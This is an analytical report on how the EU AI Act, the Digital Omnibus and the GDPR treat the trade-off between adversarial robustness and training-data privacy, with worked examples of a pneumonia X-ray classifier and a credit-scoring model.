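# Transparency about robustness and privacy trade-offs in AI: what the EU AI Act and the rules for healthcare and finance require

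## Robustness, training-data privacy and the duties at issue

A machine learning model is robust if it maintains its performance when its inputs or surroundings change, and it protects training-data privacy if it reveals little about the people whose records were used to train it. European Union law requires some degree of both from AI systems that can do people serious harm, such as systems that help to read medical scans or decide who gets a loan. Some standard methods of improving one weaken the other, so a developer may have to choose between them. The law can then impose any of three very different duties on the developer: to reach a certain level of each property, to document how it made the choice, or to tell somebody about it.

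Suppose a hospital uses a classifier to flag chest X-rays that probably show pneumonia. The hospital replaces its scanner, the new images have slightly different contrast, and the classifier starts to miss cases it used to catch. This is an accidental robustness failure. Someone could also cause one deliberately by altering a few pixels too slightly for a radiologist to notice. A privacy failure can occur even when every diagnosis is correct. Suppose the developer trained the classifier on scans from an HIV clinic, and an outsider obtains one patient's old scan and runs it through the classifier. If the classifier responds with a level of confidence it usually reaches only on its training images, the outsider can guess that the patient attended the clinic. The hospital would have no sign that this had happened.

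A bank's credit-scoring model can fail in much the same ways. If its developer trained it on data from years of low interest rates, customers with safe-looking scores may begin to default when rates rise. Or applicants may discover that keeping borrowed money in a current account for a month lifts their scores over the bank's threshold. The model could also expose private data. Someone who knows most of a former customer's details but not their income could enter different incomes into the model and keep the one whose result best matches the decision the customer received.

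### Attacks and defences

*Trustworthy AI Must Account for Interactions* (Cresswell, 2025) describes robustness broadly, as a model's ability to maintain its performance and reliability under a variety of conditions. Researchers commonly test it by simulating attacks. *Article 15* of the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, uses the term more narrowly. It applies robustness to errors, faults and inconsistencies, and places inputs designed to cause a mistake under cybersecurity. Under the Act, then, the new scanner is a robustness issue and the altered pixels are a cybersecurity issue. Resistance to deliberate alterations is usually called adversarial robustness. The distinction matters because the conflict with privacy that Cresswell describes concerns adversarial robustness, and a developer can report excellent results on faults without testing a deliberate attack.

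Even if a hospital secures its records perfectly, its model's answers can still reveal something about them, so training-data privacy requires more than database security. The outsider with the old scan was carrying out membership inference, an attempt to tell whether a given person's record was in the training data. The person guessing at an income was attempting model inversion, which means reconstructing training data from the finished model. The result may be one field of a record or a recognisable face. As Cresswell points out, a failed membership inference attack does not show that a model is safe, since a stronger attack might succeed. A developer who offers failed attacks as evidence of privacy therefore has to explain why they were serious attempts.

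Adversarial training is the main defence against altered inputs. At each step, the training software searches for the small change to an X-ray that would most mislead the current model, then trains the model on the altered image with the correct label. The developer must decide beforehand what counts as a small change.

Differential privacy is a mathematical limit that protects training data, and several kinds of training program could satisfy it. If a developer trained a model twice, once with a given patient's scan and once without it, differential privacy would require the probability of any given outcome to be nearly the same both times. A number called epsilon sets how close the probabilities must be. The closer epsilon is to zero, the less anyone can learn about that patient from the result. Developers typically meet the limit by capping the effect of each record on each training step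 and then adding random noise. The limit holds even against attacks that nobody has thought of yet, which can't be guaranteed by showing that known attacks fail.

According to Cresswell, adversarial training can increase the influence of individual records on a model, which makes membership inference easier. Cresswell adds that the capping and noise used in differential privacy tend to leave less smooth boundaries between the model's categories, which makes the model more vulnerable to altered inputs. Combining the two defences is also awkward, because adversarial training produces several altered copies of each record and the developer has to account for the effect of every copy on the privacy limit.

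### Achieving, documenting and disclosing

Suppose the developer of the X-ray classifier faced this conflict and accepted somewhat weaker privacy in return for better resistance to altered images. That may have been a good decision. What does the law now require of the developer?

A duty to achieve a property requires the model itself to be robust enough or private enough. A duty to document requires the developer to record what it did and why. A duty to disclose requires it to give some of that information to other people. A developer can fulfil any of these duties and fail the others. It might build a good model and keep no records, or keep complete records and disclose none of them. It might also keep thorough records on a model that leaks patients' data, which would make the fault easier to find but would not protect the patients.

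The AI Act contains duties of all these kinds. Article 15 sets a duty to achieve an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. The duty to document is in the European Commission's texts of *Article 11* and *Annex IV*. Before a system goes on the market, its developer must draw up technical documentation that covers, among much else, the developer's decisions about trade-offs between the Act's requirements. This report calls that part of the documentation the trade-off record. The duty to disclose is chiefly in the Commission's text of *Article 13*, which requires instructions for use to accompany the system.

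Anyone who asks for transparency about trade-offs should also specify who would receive the information: a public authority, an outside assessor, the hospital or bank that uses the system, the patient or loan applicant it affects, or the public. Which details are appropriate to disclose may depend on the audience. For example, an assessor needs to know which attacks still work on the X-ray classifier, but the developer has good reason not to publish this information.

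### Whom the AI Act binds

The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, has been in force since 1 August 2024, but its parts apply from different dates. It bans certain practices and has separate rules for general-purpose models. The duties above come from its rules on high-risk AI systems. A system can become high-risk by either of two routes, and each of the two invented cases takes a different one.

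Whether the X-ray classifier is high-risk depends on product law. Under the European Commission's text of *Article 6*, an AI system is high-risk if it is a product, or a safety component of a product, covered by the EU product legislation listed in Annex I of the Act, and if that legislation requires an outside body to assess the product before sale. The list includes the regulation on medical devices, so a classifier sold as a medical device is high-risk if it needs an outside assessment. Software that only makes images load faster probably isn't, because legislators recently excluded components that serve only convenience or efficiency, unless their failure would endanger someone's health.

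The credit-scoring model is high-risk because Annex III of the Act includes evaluating individuals' creditworthiness in its list of sensitive uses, with an exception for detecting financial fraud. A provider can argue that a listed system poses no significant risk and is therefore exempt from the high-risk rules, but it must document that assessment and register the system. The Commission has drafted *Guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems*, with practical examples, and took comments on the draft until 23 July 2026.

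Most of the duties fall on the provider. The European Commission's text of *Article 3* defines a provider as whoever develops an AI system, or has one developed, and places it on the market or puts it into service under its own name. A deployer is whoever uses a system under its own authority, except for personal, non-professional purposes. Usually a software company is the provider and the hospital using its system is the deployer. But a bank that builds a scoring model for its own use, under its own name, is both. Its instructions for use then go from one department to another rather than to an outside party.

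### Who gets to see what

The technical documentation, including the trade-off record, is for national authorities and for notified bodies, which are outside assessors designated by member states. How many outsiders read it depends on why the system counts as high-risk. A notified body examines the X-ray classifier if medical device law requires it. For uses listed in Annex III, however, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, explains that the Act at present involves outside assessors only for biometric systems. The provider of a credit-scoring model assesses its own compliance, so its trade-off record may well have no outside reader unless an authority asks for it.

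The Omnibus also lets public bodies that enforce fundamental rights law obtain the documentation they need for their work through the market surveillance authority, the national body that polices products on the market. A data protection authority investigating leaks from a credit model could plausibly request documentation this way.

Deployers receive less information than authorities do. The instructions for use must state, among other things, the level of robustness and cybersecurity that the provider has tested and that a hospital can expect. This is useful, but a hospital that reads how well the classifier resists altered images cannot tell from that figure what the provider gave up to achieve it.

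The European Commission's text of *Article 86* gives people a right to an explanation of decisions based on most kinds of listed system, if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects and they think it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. An applicant whom the bank has turned down can use this right, but the patient with the X-ray can't, because the classifier is high-risk as a product and is not on the list. The bank, as deployer, has to explain only what part the system played and the main elements of the decision. Deployers must also tell people when they use high-risk AI in decisions about them, according to a summary of the Act by the law firm Taylor Wessing.

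A privacy failure harms the people whose records trained the model, who may not be the people the model is used to make decisions about. The patients of the HIV clinic may never have visited the hospital that uses the classifier. Article 86 gives them no right to an explanation, so they have to rely on data protection law instead.

Under the European Commission's texts of *Article 71* and *Annex VIII*, providers of systems for listed uses must enter them in an EU register, most of which anyone can read. An entry for a credit-scoring model includes a short account of the data it uses and how it works, its instructions for use, and the provider's formal declaration that it complies with the Act, but not the technical documentation. A deployer that is a public authority must add a summary of its data protection impact assessment if it was required to carry one out. This summary may be the closest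 the register comes to covering training-data privacy. The X-ray classifier is not entered in this register, though it gets more scrutiny from outside assessors than the credit model does.

### When the high-risk rules apply

None of the duties in Articles 11, 13 and 15 binds anyone yet. They were due to apply to listed uses from 2 August 2026 and to AI in regulated products a year later. The Digital Omnibus, in force since 27 July 2026, moved both dates. As the law firm Cooley sets out, the delay is sixteen months for listed uses and twelve for products:

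| | Original date | Date under the Omnibus |
|---|---|---|
| Listed uses, such as credit scoring | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

The legislators' main reason was that technical standards were not ready, and neither were many of the national authorities that would have to supervise the rules. Under the Commission's original proposal, according to Cuatrecasas in *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), the rules would have applied only after the Commission had confirmed that standards and other compliance tools were available, and at most six or twelve months later. Parliament and the Council rejected that and set fixed dates. Providers therefore know when they must comply but are less certain how, because the rules will start to apply even if the standards are not ready.

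Many systems will stay outside the rules for longer, because the European Union has confirmed a grace period that applies by type and model. If a provider has lawfully sold or put into service a single unit before the relevant date, it can keep selling others of the same type and model without new obligations, as long as the design stays the same. An X-ray classifier that first reaches the market in July 2028 might therefore never need a trade-off record under the Act. A significant change of design ends the exemption. Awkwardly, this means a provider may lose it by retraining an old classifier to resist altered images, if the authorities regard the retraining as a significant change. Systems intended for use by public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case, which could include classifiers in public hospitals, depending on whether such hospitals count as public authorities.

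The content of the rules may change too, at least for products. By 2 August 2027 the Commission must adopt further legislation specifying where providers of AI in regulated products can be excused from particular requirements because product law already gives equal or better protection. The requirements that can be limited in this way include those on technical documentation, instructions for use, robustness and cybersecurity. The overall level of protection must not fall, but it is not yet clear exactly what the provider of an X-ray classifier will have to document in 2028. This power covers only systems that are high-risk through product law, so it does not apply to the credit-scoring model.

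Small and medium-sized companies can supply the technical documentation in simplified form, using a template that the Commission must produce. The original Act gave them this option, and Cuatrecasas notes that the Omnibus extends it to small mid-cap enterprises, which have outgrown the definition of a small or medium-sized company. The simplified documentation must still include the trade-off record, but the template will largely determine how much providers explain in it.

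## What the AI Act requires providers to achieve, record and disclose

Article 15 of the AI Act sets the standard for robustness without a numerical threshold. A high-risk system must reach an "appropriate level" of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and maintain it throughout its lifecycle. It must be "as resilient as possible" to errors, faults and inconsistencies. It must also be resilient to deliberate attack, with technical solutions appropriate to the circumstances and the risks. "Where appropriate", those solutions must include measures against listed attacks, such as tampering with training data, inputs designed to cause a mistake, and "confidentiality attacks".

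Adversarial training defends against inputs designed to cause a mistake. Confidentiality attacks, on the most natural reading, include membership inference and model inversion. So the same sentence of the Act covers both robustness and privacy, the two properties that trade off against each other. It applies the same qualification to both, and the Act does not rank one above the other.

### How robust is robust enough

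In *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025) went through Article 15 phrase by phrase and matched its terms to those of machine learning research. On their account, the Act separates robustness from cybersecurity by whether a problem is caused deliberately. The Commission's expert group on AI had placed resistance to attack under "technical robustness" in its 2019 ethics guidelines, but the Commission moved it to cybersecurity in its 2021 draft of the Act.

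The division also fits badly with the EU's Cybersecurity Act, which covers accidental threats as well as deliberate ones. This has some practical importance because a system certified under the Cybersecurity Act can count as meeting the AI Act's cybersecurity requirements, to the extent that the certificate covers them. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) confirms a similar shortcut for systems that satisfy the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's security law for products with digital elements. Both shortcuts apply only to the level of cybersecurity, so a provider that uses either must still keep the technical documentation.

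Nolte and colleagues treat the "appropriate level" as the general principle and "as resilient as possible" as its specific meaning for robustness. The two phrases seem to set different standards, because a classifier that works with every scanner in common use is probably robust enough for its purpose, but its provider could perhaps make it work with a few more. Nolte and colleagues soften the robustness standard because the Act also takes account of a system's intended purpose and the state of the art, and accepts some remaining risk. They infer a slightly lower standard for cybersecurity, because providers have more control over their own systems' faults than over attackers.

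If they are right, a provider has less freedom to sacrifice tolerance of faults than to sacrifice either kind of security. Suppose the noise added for differential privacy made the X-ray classifier worse at handling images from new scanners. The provider would have to explain why the classifier was still as resilient as possible. If the noise only made the classifier easier to fool with altered pixels, the provider would have the easier task of showing that the remaining resistance was appropriate.

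The Act doesn't specify how to measure any of this. Article 15 only obliges the Commission to "encourage" the development of benchmarks and measurement methods. Researchers usually compare a model's accuracy on ordinary test data with its accuracy on altered or shifted data, and call the model robust if the drop is small. Nolte and colleagues point out that the result depends on which accuracy measure the provider picks.

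Suppose 1,000 test X-rays include 100 that show pneumonia. On the original images, the classifier detects 90 of the 100 and correctly identifies 880 of the other 900 as free of pneumonia. On altered images, it detects only 50 and still correctly identifies 880. The share of pneumonia cases detected falls from 90% to 50%, but overall accuracy falls only from 97% to 93%, which a provider could describe as a modest loss. Annex IV gives some protection against this, because the provider must describe why its metrics are appropriate for the system.

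The Act also does not define "consistent" performance or the lifecycle over which it is required. Nolte and colleagues suggest that low variance over time could serve as a measure, though some variation is unavoidable and the tolerable amount depends on the context. The missing definitions are a practical problem for a bank that retrains its credit-scoring model every quarter, because each retraining may change how well the model resists manipulation and how much it reveals about the newest customers. If the bank tested both properties only once, before launch, it has no evidence that either has stayed the same.

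Article 15 also applies to whole systems, whereas most of the research concerns models. Nolte and colleagues conclude that a provider must assess each component and then combine the results. This can help the provider, because some protective measures involve no trade-off within the model. For example, instead of retraining the X-ray classifier, the provider could round the confidence scores that the software displays or limit how many scans each user can submit. Either measure would make membership inference harder without making the model easier to fool. They might not be enough, though, because an attacker who steals a copy of the model can avoid both.

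### What counts as a confidentiality attack

For training-data privacy, the most important term in Article 15 is "confidentiality attacks", which the Act doesn't define. Nolte and colleagues equate it with what researchers call privacy attacks on machine learning, which are attempts to extract information about the training data or the model itself. The term would then cover membership inference, model inversion and model theft, although model theft mainly harms the provider rather than the patients.

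The list of attacks in the cybersecurity paragraph more plausibly extends the paragraph's opening sentence than is limited by it. The opening sentence refers to attempts to alter a system's use, outputs or performance. Limiting the list to such attempts would exclude the outsider who runs an old scan through the classifier, since this alters nothing. But it would also leave "confidentiality attacks" with almost nothing to refer to, because extracting a secret from a system seldom changes it.

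The list concerns vulnerabilities specific to AI. Nolte and colleagues propose that a vulnerability counts as AI-specific if it would disappear when the provider replaced the AI model with a component that wasn't AI. Membership inference clearly meets this test, because a set of lending rules that a bank's staff wrote by hand has no training records to leak.

"Where appropriate" still gives the provider some discretion. A provider that trained its model only on public data about companies could reasonably do nothing about membership inference, but one that used scans from an HIV clinic would find it hard to defend doing nothing.

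### Balancing the requirements

A provider must deal with any conflict between these measures under Article 9, which requires a risk management system, a continuous process of identifying, evaluating and acting on risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. In the consolidated 2026 text, reproduced in Eduverse's *Requirements for high-risk AI systems*, Article 9(4) requires the provider's measures to take account of how the Act's requirements interact when applied together. The aim is to minimise risks while striking "an appropriate balance" between the measures.

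This is the closest the Act comes to a duty to look for conflicts. If the provider of the X-ray classifier chose adversarial training without examining its effect on membership inference, the provider would have trouble showing that it had considered the interaction, especially now that researchers have published on it.

Article 9(5) requires the remaining risk from each hazard, and the remaining risk of the system as a whole, to be acceptable. A provider therefore can't offset a serious privacy leak with outstanding resistance to altered images. It must reduce both risks to an acceptable level before it can trade one off against the other. It must first eliminate or reduce risks through design as far as is technically feasible, then control those it can't eliminate, and give deployers the information they need.

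The Act does not specify to whom a risk must be acceptable, or by what standard. In practice the provider judges first, and an assessor or an authority may disagree later. *Risk Reasonableness and Residual Harm under the EU AI Act* proposes to link acceptable risk to the principle from safety regulation that risks should be "as low as reasonably practicable". Regulators who use this principle typically expect a company to keep reducing a risk until the next reduction would cost far more than it is worth.

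The principle works best when a provider can improve safety by spending money or effort. Here, reducing one risk increases another, and the two risks fall on different people. The provider has to weigh the risk to a pneumonia patient whose diagnosis an attacker could change against the risk to a clinic patient whose HIV status an attacker could infer. Spending more, for example on additional training data, may reduce the conflict, but the provider still has to decide how to compare the two patients.

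Article 9(8) also requires the provider to test the system against metrics and probabilistic thresholds that it defined beforehand and that suit the system's purpose. The provider of the X-ray classifier might decide, before testing, that the classifier must still catch 85% of pneumonia cases when someone has altered the images within a stated limit. It might also decide that an attacker trying to tell whether a scan was in the training data must not be right more than 55% of the time, when guessing would be right half the time.

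If the classifier passes the first test and fails the second, the provider can declare afterwards that 60% was good enough only by changing a threshold it had already set. This safeguard depends on evidence of when the provider set the threshold. Annex IV requires dated and signed test reports but doesn't expressly require a date on the thresholds, so a careful assessor would ask for one. Article 9(8) requires the thresholds to suit the system's purpose but doesn't otherwise prevent a provider from choosing undemanding ones.

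### What the trade-off record must contain

Article 11 and Annex IV require providers to record the decision in their technical documentation. In the European Commission's text, point 2(b) of the annex requires the documentation to include "the decisions about any possible trade-off made regarding the technical solutions adopted" to meet the requirements of Chapter III, Section 2 (Articles 8 to 15). The Omnibus changed other annexes but not Annex IV.

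The clause requires providers to document "decisions" but doesn't mention reasons. An earlier item in the same point does, because it covers the key design choices together with their rationale and assumptions. Giving up some privacy in return for robustness is surely a key design choice, so the provider should record its reasons. Nolte and colleagues also conclude that providers will have to justify their decisions as well as document them.

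The phrase "any possible trade-off made" is odder, since a trade-off already made is no longer merely possible. The drafters probably meant every trade-off made, of whatever kind. The phrase is unlikely to require providers to account for every option they considered and rejected.

On this reading, a provider that never looked for a conflict has no decision to report, but its documentation would still be deficient. Annex IV also requires a detailed description of the risk management system, which must consider interactions under Article 9(4). An assessor who finds no trade-offs in the record can check this description to see whether the provider looked for any.

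The annex requires more evidence for some items than for others. For accuracy, robustness and the other relevant requirements, the provider must supply metrics, test logs and test reports. A separate item on cybersecurity reads only "cybersecurity measures put in place". A provider could satisfy this item by writing "differential privacy" without stating epsilon. It would be much harder to satisfy the item on metrics that way, because differential privacy with a very large epsilon gives almost no protection.

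Even with technical standards, providers will probably have to decide the trade-off themselves. Nolte and colleagues expect standards to offer guidance on processes and metrics but not to prescribe a balance between robustness and accuracy, such as 40% of one to 60% of the other. Article 15 names them side by side, so the clause clearly covers that trade-off, but it is less clear whether it covers trade-offs with privacy.

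### Does training-data privacy count?

Articles 8 to 15 set requirements for risk management, data governance, documentation, logging, information for deployers, human oversight, and accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. They have no separate requirement for data protection. On a narrow reading, privacy therefore belongs in a trade-off record only as resistance to confidentiality attacks, which is part of cybersecurity.

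The structure of the Act supports the narrow reading. Article 2(7) leaves the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) unaffected, apart from two specific exceptions, which suggests that legislators expected data protection authorities to deal with privacy under that law. Recital 37 of the Omnibus does not include privacy among the risks that the high-risk requirements address, which it lists as bias, unpredictable behaviour, poor robustness or accuracy, vulnerability to attack and lack of transparency. In addition, the authority that checks a bank's credit-scoring model under the Act will normally be a financial supervisor, which has no special expertise in data protection.

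The broad reading starts from Article 9, which requires providers to manage risks to fundamental rights, including the right to protection of personal data under the EU's Charter. If the X-ray classifier reveals who attended an HIV clinic, it endangers that right, whether or not the leak counts as an attack. Article 9(3) limits the duty to risks that the provider can reasonably reduce through design, development or technical information, and leakage from a model is such a risk. The list in recital 37 begins with "including", so it need not be complete, and recitals aren't binding in the way that articles are.

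The data governance rules give the broad reading some further support, but it is limited. Under Article 10, a provider's data practices must address where personal data came from and why it was first collected. Article 10 now also refers to Article 4a, which requires privacy-preserving measures when a provider uses sensitive data to correct bias. Because these rules concern data sets, a provider could follow all of them and still train a model that leaks personal data.

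The best argument for the broad reading may be the wording of Annex IV itself. The clause covers trade-offs "regarding" the technical solutions that a provider adopts to meet the requirements of Section 2, and does not mention trade-offs between the requirements themselves. Adversarial training is one such solution. If it weakens privacy, the provider has made a trade-off regarding it, even if privacy is not itself a requirement of the section.

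The broader reading would presumably not require the provider to record the electricity and computing time that adversarial training uses. The documentation is meant to show compliance with Section 2, and that includes showing that the remaining risks to fundamental rights are acceptable. A loss of privacy bears on this in a way that electricity use does not. This distinction is a reply to defenders of the narrow reading, who could object that the broader one leaves the clause without a limit.

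How much depends on the answer? Here is how the two readings would treat some choices that a provider might make:

| Choice and its cost | Narrow reading | Broad reading |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training makes the X-ray classifier more open to membership inference | Record the trade-off, as a conflict within cybersecurity | Record the trade-off |
| Differential privacy, adopted only to satisfy the GDPR, makes the classifier easier to fool | Record the level of resistance, but not necessarily what lowered it | Record the trade-off |
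| A bank deletes old customer records to protect privacy, and its credit model copes worse when interest rates rise | Address the gap in the data | Record the trade-off |

Both readings give the same result in the central case, the conflict between adversarial training and membership inference. They differ when the provider protects privacy for a reason other than security, and in what a provider can leave out. On the narrow reading, a provider that decides that measures against confidentiality attacks aren't "appropriate" for its system has no trade-off to make, and its record need not mention privacy. On the broad reading, it must at least assess the risk of leakage before deciding that.

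The broad reading seems right about Article 9 and at least arguable about Annex IV. Under that reading, a provider must keep the risk of leakage acceptable and account for it, but does not have to reach a particular level of privacy.

The European Commission could settle the matter, most naturally in the guidelines on applying Articles 8 to 15 that the Act provides for. Its *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) deal only with which systems are high-risk. The Commission can also amend Annex IV in the light of technical progress, and could use this power to name training-data privacy in the trade-off clause. However, the power covers only information needed to assess compliance with Section 2, so the same dispute might well return.

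### Who can read it

Market surveillance authorities have the widest access. *Article 74* of the AI Act requires providers to give them full access to the documentation and to the training, validation and testing data, where this is relevant and necessary for their work. Access to the training data helps them check privacy claims. For example, to find out whether membership inference works on a credit-scoring model, a tester has to know which customers were in the training data.

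Source code is harder for an authority to get. The authority must make a reasoned request, need the code to assess compliance, and have either exhausted the tests and audits it can perform with the data and documentation or found them insufficient. These conditions may not do much to hinder an authority examining a trade-off, since the documentation should already contain the decision and the test results.

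The risk of fines gives providers reason to take these requests seriously. According to Eduverse's *Artificial Intelligence Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689)*, fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover for breaching most of the obligations on companies, and €7.5 million or 1% for giving misleading information.

Authorities must keep most of what they learn confidential. *Article 78* places this duty on them, on notified bodies and on everyone else involved in applying the Act, and it explicitly protects trade secrets and source code. Authorities may request only data that is "strictly necessary" for assessing risk and exercising their powers, and they must delete it when they no longer need it. A trade-off record is likely to contain trade secrets, as well as details of attacks that still work.

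An article on Oxford Law Blogs (2025) argues that Article 78 favours companies over regulators, because the Act doesn't define "strictly necessary" and a company can often obstruct access just by claiming that something is confidential. This seems too pessimistic about the text. Article 78 lists effective inspections and audits among the interests that confidentiality must protect, and Article 74 grants full access to documentation with no exception for trade secrets, though whatever the authority obtains is subject to confidentiality. The worry is more reasonable about practice, since an authority with few technical staff may give up when a company's lawyers object. The high-risk rules don't apply yet, so nobody has seen how such a dispute over a trade-off record would end.

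A customer might obtain part of the record in one situation. A hospital that substantially modifies the X-ray classifier, for example, can become its provider under the Act, and the original provider must then cooperate. Under the European Parliament and Council's amendments, this includes handing over enough technical documentation to assess compliance, where relevant, and information about the system's known limitations and how it fails. The hospital may also get technical access for testing. A hospital that only uses the classifier as supplied does not receive this documentation, information or access.

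Ordinary deployers have to rely on the instructions for use. Article 13(3)(b) requires the instructions to state the tested levels, any known and foreseeable circumstances that may affect accuracy, robustness or cybersecurity, and any such circumstances of use that may lead to risks to health, safety or fundamental rights. For the X-ray classifier, the instructions might give the number of pneumonia cases it detects when someone has altered the images, and note that the figure is lower for portable scanners. They might also advise the hospital not to show exact confidence scores to outside users, because the scores make membership inference easier.

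These requirements concern levels and limits, not the reasons for a trade-off. The general duty in Article 13(1) doesn't require the reasons either. Its aim is to help deployers interpret a system's output and use it properly, and a hospital can do both without knowing why the provider chose a particular trade-off. The reasons would matter more to a hospital deciding whether to buy the classifier or ask for a different version, but it would have to request them from the provider, who is free to refuse.

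Even the levels may be less informative than they look. Article 13 expressly requires the metrics for accuracy but does not make clear whether the provider must also give those for robustness and cybersecurity. A statement that the classifier is "90% robust" means little unless the hospital knows how large an alteration the provider tested. The instructions must be complete and clear, so a provider that left out the size of the alteration would have a weak case that it had complied, but a more explicit rule would have been better.

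The public has access to the least information. Anyone can look up a credit-scoring model's stated levels and limits in the EU register, but the Act gives the public no right to request the trade-off record. However, Article 78 does not prevent a provider from publishing its own reasoning.

General-purpose models, such as large language models, come under separate rules in Articles 53 and 55. Margoni and King (2026), in *Authority-Mediated Trade Secrecy in the AI Act*, describe a graded system in which sensitive information goes to narrower audiences under confidentiality, while the public gets a summary of the training content. Models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes if training took more than 10^25 computing operations, also need adversarial testing and an "adequate" level of cybersecurity. Nolte and colleagues found no explicit requirement for any general-purpose model to be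 robust to accidental causes. If a company builds such a model into a high-risk system, however, the system must also satisfy Articles 8 to 15. The company may then have to account for a trade-off that another firm made when it trained the model. The Act therefore requires the two firms to agree in writing on the information and technical access the company needs, even if the supplier releases the model under an open-source licence.

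## What data protection law requires

The GDPR protects the HIV clinic's patients more directly than the AI Act does, and it already applies, while the AI Act's high-risk rules do not yet. Its duties fall mainly on the controller, the person or organisation that decides why and how to process personal data. The developer of the X-ray classifier is the controller when it trains the model on the clinic's scans, and the hospital is the controller when it runs its own patients' X-rays through the finished classifier. A bank that trains a credit-scoring model on its customers' records and then uses it to score loan applicants is the controller both times.

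### Security, design and impact assessment

Article 5 of the GDPR lists principles that every controller must follow, such as keeping personal data secure and accurate. The controller must also be able to demonstrate that it complies. A developer whose model leaks no personal data must therefore still be able to show that it doesn't.

Article 32 turns the security principle into a duty to take measures appropriate to the risk, given the state of the art and the cost. It lists the confidentiality, integrity, availability and resilience of processing systems without ranking them. Membership inference threatens confidentiality, and altered pixels arguably threaten integrity, since the hospital could record a false diagnosis for a patient. On that reading, Article 32 covers both sides of the trade-off, and a controller has to weigh them to decide which measures are appropriate.

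The two risks often belong to different controllers. The developer is responsible for the clinic's patients, and the hospital for its own. When the developer chooses a training method, Article 32 doesn't clearly oblige it to consider a future hospital patient whose X-ray it will never process. The bank is responsible for both former customers and new applicants, so it has a stronger reason under the GDPR to weigh privacy against robustness than the classifier's developer does.

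Article 25 requires data protection by design. The controller must build the data protection principles into its processing from the moment it chooses its methods, so a developer considering adversarial training should ask at that point whether the training would make membership inference easier. Article 25 doesn't mention robustness, but the measures it requires depend partly on their cost and the purpose of the processing. A developer could argue that a stronger privacy measure was inappropriate because it would have made the classifier too easy to fool. Robustness is therefore relevant under Article 25 only as a reason to do less for privacy, and the article doesn't require any particular level of it.

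Under Article 35, a controller must carry out a data protection impact assessment before any processing that is likely to pose a high risk to people's rights and freedoms. Training on a large set of medical scans will normally qualify. The controller must describe the processing, examine whether it is necessary and proportionate, and set out the risks to people and the measures against them. A bank's assessment could reasonably cover both the risk that an outsider infers a former customer's income and the risk that an applicant gets an unaffordable loan because the model performs poorly when interest rates rise. If one measure reduces the first risk and increases the second, a careful controller would record that. Article 35 doesn't expressly require this, however, so a controller could list both risks without connecting them.

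The controller must consult its data protection officer, if it has one, about the assessment. If a high risk would remain despite its measures, it must also consult the data protection authority before it starts processing the data. The authority can demand the assessment and other evidence of compliance at any time. Hospitals that buy the classifier, the clinic's patients and the public have no right to read these documents.

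On 24 November 2026 the European Parliament approved a change that would excuse small mid-cap companies from keeping records of low-risk processing, as Pliauškaitė reports in *Notes from the IAPP Europe*, a round-up from an association of privacy professionals. The Council still has to agree. The change would hardly help a developer that trains on scans from an HIV clinic, because that processing is not low-risk.

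### When a model counts as anonymous

All these duties apply only to personal data, and it isn't obvious that a finished classifier contains any. If it doesn't, the developer can sell it and the hospital can use it without further GDPR duties to the clinic's patients, although the GDPR still covers the training. In September 2024 the Irish data protection authority asked the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national authorities, whether a model trained on personal data is always anonymous. The EDPB answered in *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) that such a model is not always anonymous and that authorities must decide case by case.

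A model that exists to give out personal data, such as one that imitates a particular person's voice, can't be anonymous. The X-ray classifier is harder, because its purpose is to draw conclusions about new patients and not about the old ones. In the EDPB's view, information about the old ones may still be "absorbed" in the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. The model counts as anonymous only if two likelihoods are insignificant for every person whose data trained it:

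- that someone could extract that person's data directly from the model
- that someone could obtain it by querying the model, whether on purpose or by accident

Authorities must consider all the means that the controller or anyone else is reasonably likely to use. Relevant factors include time, cost, available technology and any other information the attacker may have. A developer can't assume that no attacker has a patient's old scan, as the outsider in the earlier example does.

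This threshold is firmer than anything in the AI Act. Suppose the X-ray classifier passes the test, and the developer then retrains it adversarially. If that makes membership inference feasible, the classifier may become personal data, and every hospital with a copy may be processing information about people who attended the clinic. The EDPB says such a hospital should check that the developer didn't train the model unlawfully, and that the check should be more thorough when the hospital's own use carries greater risks. A developer's choice about robustness can therefore create legal duties for organisations that had no part in that choice.

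A developer that doesn't claim its model is anonymous doesn't have to meet this threshold. It only has to keep the data appropriately secure and meet the GDPR's other requirements, such as having a legal basis for the processing.

The EDPB also accepts that authorities may expect less testing of an internal model that only employees can use than of one that anyone can download. A bank that keeps its scoring model on its own servers might therefore be freer to use adversarial training than a company that ships its classifier to hundreds of hospitals.

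### The evidence the Board expects

Opinion 28/2024 gives authorities a list of evidence to look for, though a controller may use other methods if they protect people equally well. The list starts with the model's design, where authorities should examine how the developer chose and filtered its data, whether it limited overfitting (a model's tendency to fit its training examples too closely), and whether it used techniques such as differential privacy. They should also look for audits and code reviews that confirm the developer built what it had planned.

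The EDPB lists attacks that models should be tested against, including membership inference, model inversion and several methods of extracting or reconstructing training data. Passing a test is evidence of resistance only to that attack, so authorities should consider the scope, frequency and quality of the tests as well as their results. The documentation should ideally state who tested the model, when, how and how extensively. It should also include the ratio of training data to parameters and the threat model, which is the developer's account of the attackers it considered.

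The burden of proof is on the controller. If an authority can't confirm from the documentation and its own assessment that the measures were effective, it can find, without first extracting a patient's scan from the model, that the controller has failed in its duty of accountability.

An average success rate isn't enough to show that the likelihood is insignificant for every person. Suppose an attacker has 20,000 scans, half of them from the training data, and tries to tell which ones those are. For 19,000 ordinary scans, the attack does no better than chance and is right about 9,500 times. For the other 1,000 scans, which are unusual and half of which are from the training data, it is always right. Its overall accuracy is about 52.5%, below the 55% limit that the provider in the earlier example set for itself. But if the attacker can recognise the unusual scans, it can be certain that 500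 patients' scans were in the training data.

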